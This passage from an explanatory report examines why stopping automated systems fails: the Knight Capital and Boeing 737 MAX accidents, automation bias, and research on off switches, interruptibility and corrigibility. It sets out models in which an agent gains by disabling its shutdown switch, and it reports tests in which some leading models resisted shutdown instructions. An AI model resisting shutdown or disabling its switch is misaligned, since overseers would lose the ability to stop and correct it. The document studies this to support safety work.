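The difficulty in stopping a machine is usually knowing when to stop it, rather than communicating fast enough. "Stop" takes a single bit, which is all the EEG computer sent to Baxter's controller in each trial, and at Musk's rate a person could send tens of thousands of bits a day. If an agent has written 10,000 lines of code overnight, an implant that let its supervisor type a thousand times faster wouldn't help her identify which line was dangerous.

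Musk's supporters could reply that symbiosis means more than fast typing, because a person joined to an AI would share its ability to understand the code. That might improve the supervisor's judgement, but some of the improvement would come from an AI system that might have the same faults as the one she was supervising. She could check its advice only with her own unaided judgement. A second AI model on an ordinary screen could give her the same advice without surgery, and she could turn it off.

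### Implants in healthy people

The participants in the cursor study had lost much of their ability to move, and an implant offered them abilities they couldn't easily get otherwise. A healthy supervisor would risk infection, bleeding and other complications of brain surgery just to replace a button. The benefit would go mainly to other people, so a doctor couldn't justify the operation as treatment. Living kidney donors also accept surgical risks to help others, but a donated kidney is much harder to substitute for than an implant that does the job of a button.

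Workers would find it hard to consent freely to a brain implant if their jobs depended on having one. UNESCO adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. According to a summary from its Canadian, German and British national commissions, employers should use neurotechnology only if workers opt in freely and can opt out at any time. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* adds that states should prohibit direct or indirect pressure to use it for enhancement. An employer who reserved the best-paid safety jobs for people with implants would be applying such pressure, as would a government that required implants for supervising military AI.

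The right to opt out also makes the implant less useful as a safety device. A worker can take off a cap in seconds, but removing an implant requires another operation. If the worker switches the implant off instead, there must be another way to stop the machine, so the employer would have to keep the button.

The recommendation isn't legally binding. According to Inside Privacy, it could still influence later laws, since UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI partly inspired the EU's AI Act.

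Brain recordings can also contain more than the employer needs. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues say that their electrodes would pick up other mental activity along with the error signal. An employer could search these recordings for signs of fatigue or inattention and penalise the worker. UNESCO's recommendation would bar employers from collecting brain data outside working hours or for purposes that workers haven't agreed to, but workers would still have their implants after work. As a safeguard, the device could process the signal itself, send out only the stop command and delete the rest.

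Finally, an attacker could tamper with the implant. They could forge the stop signal to halt the machine whenever they liked, or block it to disable the safeguard without the supervisor knowing. An attack on an ordinary button could do the same, but it wouldn't expose anyone's brain data. Some implants, such as those for Parkinson's disease, also stimulate the brain, and an attacker who controlled one of these could harm the supervisor directly. UNESCO's recommendation calls for common cybersecurity standards, which would reduce these risks to the supervisor, but using a button would avoid them.

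## Override switches in trading and aviation

Two accidents involving software much simpler than today's AI show how people can fail to stop a machine that has an off switch. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital took 45 minutes to stop a faulty program. In 2019, the pilots of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX disconnected a faulty automatic system within 40 seconds, but the aircraft still crashed. Neither program could plan or resist being stopped.

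### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, investigated the accident. Its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the accident to SMARS, a program that split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges.

SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using the function in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without checking whether Power Peg still worked.

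In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to replace the old code on all eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody else checked the work, and no written procedure required a second person to do so.

On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which no longer had a counter, so it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. SMARS made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 parent orders.

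From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't linked to any control that could block orders. Their monitoring screen raised no alarms, didn't show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held shares from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

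They looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Rolling back is often a sensible response to a bad software release, but the incoming orders still carried the flag, which now activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight lost more than $460 million:

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million per minute,

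or about $170,000 per second. The loss didn't grow evenly, because it depended on the prices at which Knight could later get rid of the shares. But on average, ten minutes of looking for the fault cost about $100 million.

Of the five steps of a stop, Knight failed at noticing and deciding. Nothing in the SEC's account suggests that disconnecting SMARS would have been difficult, but staff had no clear guidance on when to do it. Disconnecting would also have interrupted legitimate customer orders, so staff who believed they were a few minutes from a repair may have thought it better to wait.

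A US rule already required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders. Before the rule took effect in 2011, Knight reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups had a shutdown for certain strategies when they breached their profit-and-loss limits. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

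### Kill functions and circuit breakers

The European Union now requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function. The requirement is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6, a technical standard under the MiFID II directive on financial markets. A firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every trading venue it uses. It must also know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from.

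Under ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, a firm's kill function can combine switches and procedures instead of being a single button, as long as one decision is enough to withdraw all the firm's orders at once. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires exchanges to have a kill function too. They can use it when a firm asks them to because it is technically unable to delete its own orders, or when they find erroneous duplicates.

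Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have been enough at Knight. Millions of its orders had already become trades, and SMARS would have kept sending new ones until someone shut it down. RTS 6 also requires firms to have a way to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and to review and test it every year. Both the trader and a risk team that doesn't answer to the trader must monitor the trading, and monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.

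At Knight's average rate of loss, those five seconds would have cost about $850,000, and then taking a minute to decide would have cost another $10 million. Another provision of RTS 6 removes this delay by limiting how many times an algorithm can repeat a strategy. Once the algorithm reaches the limit, the system shuts off automatically and stays off until a designated employee turns it back on. This would probably have helped Knight more than a kill function, because the problem was endless repetition.

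Exchange circuit breakers also work without a human decision, but they stop everyone's trading instead of one firm's. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close halts trading in all listed shares for 15 minutes, unless it happens late in the day. A 20% fall closes the market until the next day. The 7% breaker tripped four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed each time.

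A circuit breaker responds only to prices, so it can miss a faulty program that isn't moving them far. Knight was trading 154 stocks, and it dominated trading in 37 whose prices moved by more than 10%. A breaker set at 10% for each stock would probably not have halted trading in most of the 154. Circuit breakers can also cause trouble. China introduced one in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it had closed the market early on two days. Critics argued that traders had rushed to sell before it tripped.

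### The 737 MAX and its cutout switches

An airliner has a small horizontal wing at the tail, called the stabiliser, whose angle affects whether the nose tends to rise or fall. Pilots adjust this angle, or trim, with thumb switches that control an electric motor, or by hand with a wheel in the cockpit. On the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS that used the same motor to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS operated only with the autopilot off and the wing flaps up, and it originally relied on one sensor at a time.

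In October 2018, false sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Regulators then had airlines give pilots Boeing's instructions for handling unwanted trim movements, but not formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), reconstructs the flight from its recorders. Shortly after take-off, the left angle-of-attack sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right sensor's never went above 15.3. MCAS used the false reading once the flaps were up and the autopilot had disconnected.

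The table starts with the first MCAS command. Just before this command, the stabiliser was set at 4.6, on a scale where zero is fully nose-down and 4 is neutral.

| Minutes and seconds | Event | Stabiliser setting afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | MCAS trims nose-down for nine seconds | 2.1 |
| 0:14 | The captain trims nose-up for about two seconds | 2.3 |
| 0:22 | MCAS trims down again, and the captain counters it | 2.3 |
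| 0:38 | The crew probably moves the cutout switches | 2.3 |
| 0:43 | MCAS issues a third command, but the stabiliser doesn't move | 2.3 |
| 3:11 | The crew has restored power and briefly trims nose-up | 2.3 |
| 3:21 | MCAS trims down for about five seconds | 1.0 |
| 3:44 | The recordings end | |

The aircraft hit the ground at high speed, killing all 157 people on board.

The cutout switches worked, as the third command shows, but they disconnected the motor that both MCAS and the pilots' thumb switches used. That left only the hand wheel to move the stabiliser, which was still set well nose-down. The first officer tried the wheel and said it wasn't working. According to FlightGlobal, the aircraft was flying at 340 knots at the time, with its trim off by 2.5 units.

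The force of the air on the stabiliser rises with the square of the aircraft's speed, which makes the trim wheel harder to turn. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* reports that in a simulator the wheel wouldn't move above 220 knots when the trim was off by 2.5 degrees or more. One unit on the trim scale is one degree, so Flight 302 had reached that error at 340 knots, where the load on the stabiliser was about 2.4 times what it would have been at 220 knots ((340 ÷ 220)² ≈ 2.4).

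While the motor was disconnected, the pilots pulled on their control columns with an average force of 94 pounds to keep the nose up. The nose tended to drop when only one of them pulled. After two and a half minutes they restored power to the motor, probably because nothing else could move the stabiliser. That also reconnected MCAS, which pushed the nose down again ten seconds later.

The aircraft would have been much easier to fly if the captain had used the thumb switches to bring the trim close to neutral before the crew cut the power. US instructions issued after the Lion Air crash mentioned this possibility in a note. A switch that disconnected only the automatic trim would also have helped. Earlier 737s had separate cutouts for automatic trim and for the pilots' electric trim, so a crew could turn off the first and still use the thumb switches.

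Investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed. Engine power stayed near its take-off setting for most of the flight, which made the trim problem worse. EAIB explains that the false sensor data also stopped the automatic throttle from receiving valid commands, without any explicit alert. The pilots could still have pulled the thrust levers back by hand. According to Aviation Week, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) told EAIB that a crew following existing procedures could have recovered the aircraft. France's investigation bureau, BEA (2023), agreed with EAIB about the role of MCAS but wanted more analysis of the crew's performance, particularly before MCAS activated.

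An earlier flight supports the NTSB's view that recovery was possible. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They moved the cutout switches, trimmed with the hand wheel and landed safely in Jakarta. But a third pilot travelling in the cockpit helped them, and their aircraft was slow enough and close enough to being in trim that they could still turn the wheel. The switch could save an aircraft only if the crew used it before the trim became unmanageable.

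Stopping an AI agent can cause a similar problem. If someone stops an agent halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new database, both databases may be incomplete. If the stop also disables the tools needed to finish the move, staff may have to restart the agent before they understand what went wrong.

### Reaction time and automation bias

Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would begin responding to an unwanted MCAS command within about four seconds. A US House committee that investigated the aircraft reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator. On Flight 302, the first command moved the stabiliser 2.5 units in nine seconds. At that rate it would move about 1.1 units in four seconds, so a pilot who took ten seconds to respond would face more than twice the trim error of one who took four.

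The test pilot's job was to look for problems. An ordinary supervisor who watches a system work correctly for months may come to trust it too much, which psychologists call automation bias. The supervisor may then follow the machine's wrong advice, or miss a problem because the machine hasn't flagged it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, while others watched the same instruments without help. When the computer failed to flag an event, participants who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Some also followed its wrong recommendations, even though the instruments contradicted them. The participants were students, so the experiment can't show how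 trained professionals would do.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified 50 breast scans. Each scan came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten scans and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%.

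Experience helped, but even the experts were wrong more than half the time when the AI was wrong. This is a serious weakness in any plan that relies on a person to approve an AI system's actions. The EU's AI Act, which requires a way to stop high-risk systems, also asks that their human supervisors be made aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much if the supervisor has no independent way to check the answer. One remedy is to have supervisors record their own judgement before they see the machine's, though this gives up some of the time that automation was meant to save.

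Automation bias doesn't explain everything that went wrong in the two accidents. Knight's staff overlooked automated warnings rather than trusting them too much, and the Ethiopian pilots recognised that they had a flight control problem. The pilots also had to work through several alarms, some of them false. One false stall warning shook the control column almost until the end of the flight. A supervisor of AI systems could get too few alarms for months and then too many in the first minute of an emergency.

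### When rehearsed stops work

Airline pilots are much better at abandoning a take-off. Before each flight, they calculate a decision speed, called V1, from factors such as the aircraft's weight and the runway length. Up to that speed they can still stop on the runway, and beyond it they should normally continue. They rehearse the decision in simulators, and a callout marks when the aircraft reaches V1.

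A training guide that the US Federal Aviation Administration produced with the aviation industry in the 1990s estimated that crews abandoned about one take-off in 3,000. About one take-off in 4.5 million ended with the aircraft running off the runway after an attempt to stop. Dividing one figure by the other gives

4,500,000 ÷ 3,000 = 1,500,

so only about one abandoned take-off in 1,500 ended that way. Crews abandon most take-offs at low speed, when stopping is easy, so this rate makes high-speed stops look safer than they are. But more than half of the overruns happened when crews tried to stop after V1, so many of the failures came from departing from the rule.

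These stops work partly because the crew does the hardest part, working out the stopping distance, before any emergency. A successful stop also leaves the aircraft on the runway, where everyone can get out. By contrast, Knight's staff had no rule for when to disconnect, and the Ethiopian crew still had to fly the aircraft after using the cutout switches.

AI companies could decide beforehand which foreseeable failures require a shutdown, who can order it without asking permission, and what staff will do with unfinished work. They could then rehearse the whole sequence, including the recovery, instead of only checking that the switch works. RTS 6 already requires trading firms to do much of this.

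Rehearsal helps less when the failure is unfamiliar or happens too late to stop safely. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, the sensor readings began to diverge 12 seconds after the automatic callout of V1, the speed beyond which a takeoff cannot be safely aborted. The aircraft was already in the air, so the crew could no longer abort the takeoff, the stop that pilots practise most.

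## Building an AI that lets itself be switched off

Knight's trading program and Boeing's flight software did nothing to keep themselves running, but a more capable system might. If an AI agent can plan and has learned that people can switch it off, it may treat the switch as an obstacle to its task. Researchers have proposed several ways to build an agent that lets people switch it off, but they still disagree about how hard the problem is.

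### Why an agent might avoid shutdown

An AI can have a reason to resist being switched off even if it has no survival instinct. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, imagines a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, and points out that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose the robot succeeds 95% of the time if it keeps running, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% if it leaves the switch alone, and 95% if it disables the switch. The robot will therefore disable the switch unless doing so lowers its chance of success by more than 9.5 percentage points in some other way, such as through lost time.

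The same calculation applies to nearly any task. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, made this general point in 2008, and philosophers now call it instrumental convergence, because agents with very different goals would converge on the same means. The worry is older. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, which Russell's robot would have a reason to prevent.

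The argument applies only to an agent that knows about its switch and can interfere with it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) contrasts such an agent with MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. MuZero doesn't know that people can shut it down and has no way to stop them, so they can do so whatever goal it appears to pursue. An agent that can access the web and run code could learn about its switch and interfere with it.

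### Interruptions during learning

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more. If people interrupt it, it can learn behaviour they didn't intend. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Orseau and Armstrong, gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains on half of the robot's trips outdoors, and each time someone shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Its average reward for going out falls to 0.5, less than it earns for sorting, and it learns to stay indoors. An agent could similarly learn to avoid the off button or the people who press it.

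Orseau and Armstrong deal with this by treating an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behaviour, not as an event in its surroundings. When an operator presses the button, a separate set of rules takes over, which might make a robot stop moving or back away from a cliff. They call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Such an agent has no reason to avoid interruptions, because it doesn't expect any.

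Whether an agent learns this depends on a detail of the learning method. The paper uses a small example, which can be pictured as a robot with two rooms. It can stay in the first room and earn 0.9 at every step, or go back and forth between the rooms and earn 1 at every step. Each later step counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, going back and forth is worth

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2,

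and staying put is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the robot should move. Now suppose that an operator interrupts it on half of its visits to the second room, and that it earns nothing on those steps.

Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate of what each action is worth. After each step it adjusts the estimate towards

reward + 0.5 × (value of the *best* next action).

An interruption forces the robot to take a poor action in the second room, but it doesn't change which action would have been best. The formula still gives 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 for moving into that room, so the robot keeps moving there, as it would without the interruption.

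Sarsa, a similar method, adjusts its estimate towards

reward + 0.5 × (value of the next action *actually taken*).

The forced action earns nothing now and at best leads to normal running afterwards, so it is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. The formula therefore gives 2 half the time and 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 the other half. The average is 1.75, less than the 1.8 for staying put. Later interruptions lower the estimate further. The Sarsa robot learns to stay in the first room, where nobody interrupts it. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by having Sarsa use an action the robot would have chosen itself instead of the forced one.

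The proof requires some presses of the button to fail while the agent is learning, because the agent has to keep exploring to learn properly, and it can't if every press works. Under one schedule that the theorem allows, the chance of failure is 1/√n after n visits to the same situation, which is 10% after 100 visits and 1% after 10,000. Those rates are too high for an emergency stop. A developer can avoid the problem by finishing training before adding the button, but not if the agent keeps learning after it is deployed.

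The guarantee also covers only some learning methods. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), policy-gradient methods are not safely interruptible as they stand, though a simple change sometimes makes them so. Developers commonly use methods of this type to train language models, so the Q-learning result doesn't carry over to today's agents. The theorem also concerns only what an agent learns from interruptions, but a language model learns about off switches from its training text before anyone interrupts it.

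Even when it works, the remedy can leave an agent badly prepared to be stopped. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that its owners switch off at 2 a.m. every night. The owners would want it to finish or hand over its work first, but a robot that acts as though nobody will interrupt it might start moving a customer database at 1:59. Orseau and Armstrong leave this problem open and suggest it may need a completely different solution.

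### The off-switch game

An agent could also have a positive reason to leave its off switch alone if it thinks the person holding the switch knows something it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this as a game between a human and a robot. The robot's goal is to do whatever is good for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the human, U, may be positive or negative, while switching off is worth 0. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

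Suppose the robot thinks that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, and that the human knows which.

| What the robot does | If the action is good (90%) | If the action is bad (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | +10 | −20 | 7 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defers to a faultless human | +10 | 0 | 9 |

Deferring is worth 2 more than acting, because the human prevents the bad outcome (0.1 × 20 = 2). In general, with a faultless human, deferring yields the larger of U and 0, so on average it is at least as good as acting or switching off. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot doesn't need an extra rule to respect the switch, since a press is useful information about what the human wants.

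Real people make mistakes. Suppose the human chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e.

This is more than 7 only while e is below 2/11, or about 18%. If the human errs more often than that, a robot that is trying to help will do better by ignoring the switch. The radiologists misled by wrong computer suggestions had an error rate well above this.

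As the robot improves, the human must make fewer mistakes for deferring to be worthwhile. If the action is good with probability 0.99 instead of 0.9, acting alone is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so deferring is better only if the human is wrong less than about 2% of the time. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by deferring to a faultless human and loses by deferring to anyone else. Such a robot can still be wrong, and people most need the switch when it is.

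The two kinds of human error have different effects. If the supervisor never blocks a good action but misses a share m of the bad ones, deferring is worth 9 − 2m, which never falls below 7. The robot therefore has no reason to disable the switch, even if the supervisor approves everything and so protects no one. A robot's willingness to keep its switch is weak evidence that the switch will prevent harm.

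Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think that a machine should always defer. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. They also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from deferring = σ² × S − |μ| × C.

S measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's real value, and C is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. If the human pressed the button at random, S would be zero and deferring could only do harm. The gain from deferring grows with S and with the robot's uncertainty, σ².

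Making the robot as unsure as possible would make it less useful, because it couldn't tell which actions are worth proposing. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance between a robot that is too certain to let people stop it and one that is too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that uncertainty reduces usefulness more sharply when the robot has more actions to choose from, so a general-purpose agent would lose more than a robot with only two possible actions.

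The game also assumes that asking the human has no downside. In the example, deferring gains 2, so if the delay loses more than 2, the robot should act alone, however good the human's judgement is. In the game, the human's decision is also the robot's only source of information about U. A robot that could learn about U in some other way might do better to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

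*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases in which the human and the machine each know things the other doesn't. For example, a medical robot may have seen a test result showing that a drug is safe, while the doctor hasn't. The doctor may stop the treatment for sensible reasons and still be wrong. People who supervise an agent that has read 10,000 documents overnight will often be in the doctor's position.

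The most important assumption is that the robot wants what is good for the human. Developers don't know how to guarantee this, and they hoped the off switch would mostly remove the need to. When a human presses the switch, a robot that cares only about coffee learns nothing that could change its plans.

### Corrigibility and indifference

*Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, gives a fuller account of the properties they wanted. Thorstad (2026) lists their criteria in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. These criteria require much more than obeying a stop command, since an agent could obey every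 command that reached it and still leave a broken button unrepaired.

Designers can remove an agent's incentive to resist shutdown by rewarding it for shutting down. Suppose it expects to score 7 if it keeps running and 0 if it stops. A bonus of 7 for stopping makes it indifferent between the two. The bonus must always equal what the agent itself expects to gain by running. With a bonus of 6, the agent would still rather keep running, and with a bonus of 8, it would try to get people to switch it off.

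Even an exact bonus only makes an agent indifferent to whether it is switched off. The agent won't use any resources to block the button, but it won't use any to repair the button either, and it has no reason to build one into any new agent it creates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that Soares's team could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

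Designers could instead give the agent an incentive to shut down. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier model of an agent that receives a penalty at every moment until it shuts down, so it does so as soon as it can. The paper calls such an agent fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts down instead of working.

### Thornley's three theorems

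Thornley, a philosopher, wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems that show why these requirements conflict.

The First Theorem covers an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the agent does nothing and 10% if it interferes, and that the agent values running at 10 and stopping at 4. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, and interfering is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. More generally, the theorem shows that under six conditions, any agent that prefers to keep running will reliably try to prevent the press, and any agent that prefers to stop will try to cause it.

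Most of the conditions look harmless. For instance, the agent must think at least one step ahead and prefer a higher chance of a better outcome. The most questionable is that the agent doesn't consider interfering with the button bad in itself.

An agent could escape the theorem by having no preference about the button, but the Second Theorem shows that a useful agent can rarely do this. Thornley imagines an agent that can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and that prefers more facts to fewer within each length. Suppose it is indifferent between finding three facts in a short run and three in a long run. It prefers four in a long run to three in a long run, so it must also prefer four in a long run to three in a short one. The agent can therefore be indifferent between any given short run and at most one long run, which means it can lack a preference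 in at most six of the 36 possible pairs. In the other 30 or more, it cares how long it runs, and so it cares about the button.

Interfering also takes time and effort, which might deter an agent, but the Third Theorem suggests that this won't be enough to stop a patient one. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to control the button. If the fact-finding agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, it may give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding the 101. An agent that didn't care about tomorrow would be easier to shut down, but few people would find it useful.

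Thornley thinks that training the agent to dislike interfering with the button can be at most part of the solution. Trainers can penalise the kinds of interference they think of, but no simple rule defines interference, and the agent may learn to avoid only the particular acts they penalised. The dislike may also be strong enough to prevent interference throughout training but too weak to prevent it when the agent meets an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goal. Nobody can yet inspect a trained model well enough to rule out either failure.

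### An agent that doesn't mind when it stops

Thornley proposes dropping Completeness, an assumption behind his Second and Third Theorems. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. People often have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, where neither is true. Someone who can't choose between a job in Paris and one in Tokyo probably still can't choose after the Paris employer adds £10 to the salary. If she had been exactly indifferent, the extra £10 would have made her prefer Paris.

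He wants an agent with such a gap between any two runs of different lengths. It would prefer five facts to four when the runs are the same length, but it would have no preference between any long run and any short one. The Second Theorem's reasoning then fails, because it starts from an exact indifference that this agent doesn't have. The agent has no reason to give anything up for a longer run, or to shorten its run.

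An agent with no preference between shorter and longer runs may still interfere with the button, since it has nothing against a longer run. The proposal also needs the agent to avoid any option that leaves it worse off at every run length. Interfering usually takes time or resources. If that leaves the agent with fewer facts in both short and long runs, it will leave the button alone. This argument gives no protection when interfering takes no time or resources.

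According to Thorstad, Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, developed a reward to train agents in this way and tested it in small grid-shaped games. They scored the agents on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when an agent is equally likely to choose each available run length. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores about 0.47. Usefulness compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of the same length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

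Thorstad objects that an agent can score perfectly on this definition of usefulness and still perform far worse than it could. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent chooses the long run and gets 100. A neutral agent in effect picks a run at random, with equal odds, and averages 50.5, yet both agents have perfect usefulness scores. With two possible lengths, the neutral agent loses at most half of what it could have collected, but with ten it could lose up to 90%. He calls this loss a safety tax, meaning performance that a developer gives up to make a system safer.

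Building an agent to let itself be switched off makes it less useful only where its own choices affect how long it runs. An agent that sorts invoices until its owner switches it off at six o'clock loses no usefulness. Owners could often set the length of the run themselves, so that the agent's choices don't affect it. That would be harder with a robot that has to decide when to recharge its battery.

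*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines these ideas with the off-switch game. In its model, the human sends the machine a shutdown instruction along with information about her preferences. One condition is that the machine's preferences between tasks and its preferences about being on or off shouldn't depend on each other. This would prevent the machine from giving up its off switch to get a better result. This is a mathematical model, and someone would still have to train a real agent to meet its conditions.

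### The case against a catastrophic conclusion

Thorstad doubts that the problem is as serious as this work suggests. Some people argue that AI could cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Others answer that we could switch it off, and the reply is that this would be difficult. Thorstad says that reply needs evidence that agents would resist a shutdown request even when carrying on would lead to an existential catastrophe. He finds that the existing arguments don't establish this without large extra assumptions.

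He begins with instrumental convergence. Staying on may help an agent achieve one goal, but it can have others, such as respecting what people want, that may count against resisting shutdown. The coffee robot resists because it cares only about coffee. A catastrophe would also ruin most of the things an agent might be trying to do. Anyone who concludes that catastrophe will follow has to show that real agents will care too little about people, or about anything else a catastrophe would destroy.

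*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes related objections to a formal argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It argues that their results concern shutdown avoidance rather than catastrophe, and that feasible technical fixes could remove the threat. It also points out that we can infer little about how a particular agent will behave from what most possible sets of values would lead to, because nobody picks an agent's values at random.

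Thorstad makes much the same complaint about a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that fits its training. If one such set makes shutdown the best choice in some new situation, exchanging the reward for shutdown with that of a state the agent could keep returning to gives an equally likely set that favours staying on. If there are nine such states, each set that favours shutdown has nine counterparts that favour staying on, so shutdown looks improbable.

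But the assumption implies that an agent learns nothing from training about situations it hasn't met. Thorstad gives the example of a person who finds an unattended albino snake. She has never been in that situation, but she has learned not to steal, so the number of other things she could do with the snake hardly matters. Language models generalise too, if imperfectly. A model that has learned to stop when people ask may well stop in a situation its trainers never thought of.

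He answers Thornley's First Theorem with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but drops it when he asks. The theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A request gives an agent that cares about people's wishes a reason to comply, and is also a warning that something may be wrong.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the warning can change an agent's decision. Suppose an agent values carrying on at +10 if all goes well and −1,000 if there is a disaster, and puts the chance of disaster at 0.1%. Carrying on is worth 9.99 − 1 = 8.99, so it would rather not stop. If an urgent request raises its estimate to 5%, carrying on is worth 9.5 − 50 = −40.5, so it now prefers to shut down, even though its values haven't changed.

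### What the tests show

Researchers have reported that some leading models sometimes carry on with a task, or otherwise resist, when told to shut down. Thorstad accepts this and expects some future systems to do the same, but he rejects the inference that they would resist in a catastrophe. The study he considers most comprehensive, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, used a single task in which carrying on would have done no significant harm. Most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one of the 13 models. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting when told either how to comply or why they were being shut down. One interpretation is that the models were largely confused about what people wanted.

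This is a fair account of the evidence, but it understates the problem by blaming one model. The three most capable models all resisted shutdown most of the time before the researchers added clearer instructions. An operator in an emergency may not have time to find the right wording.

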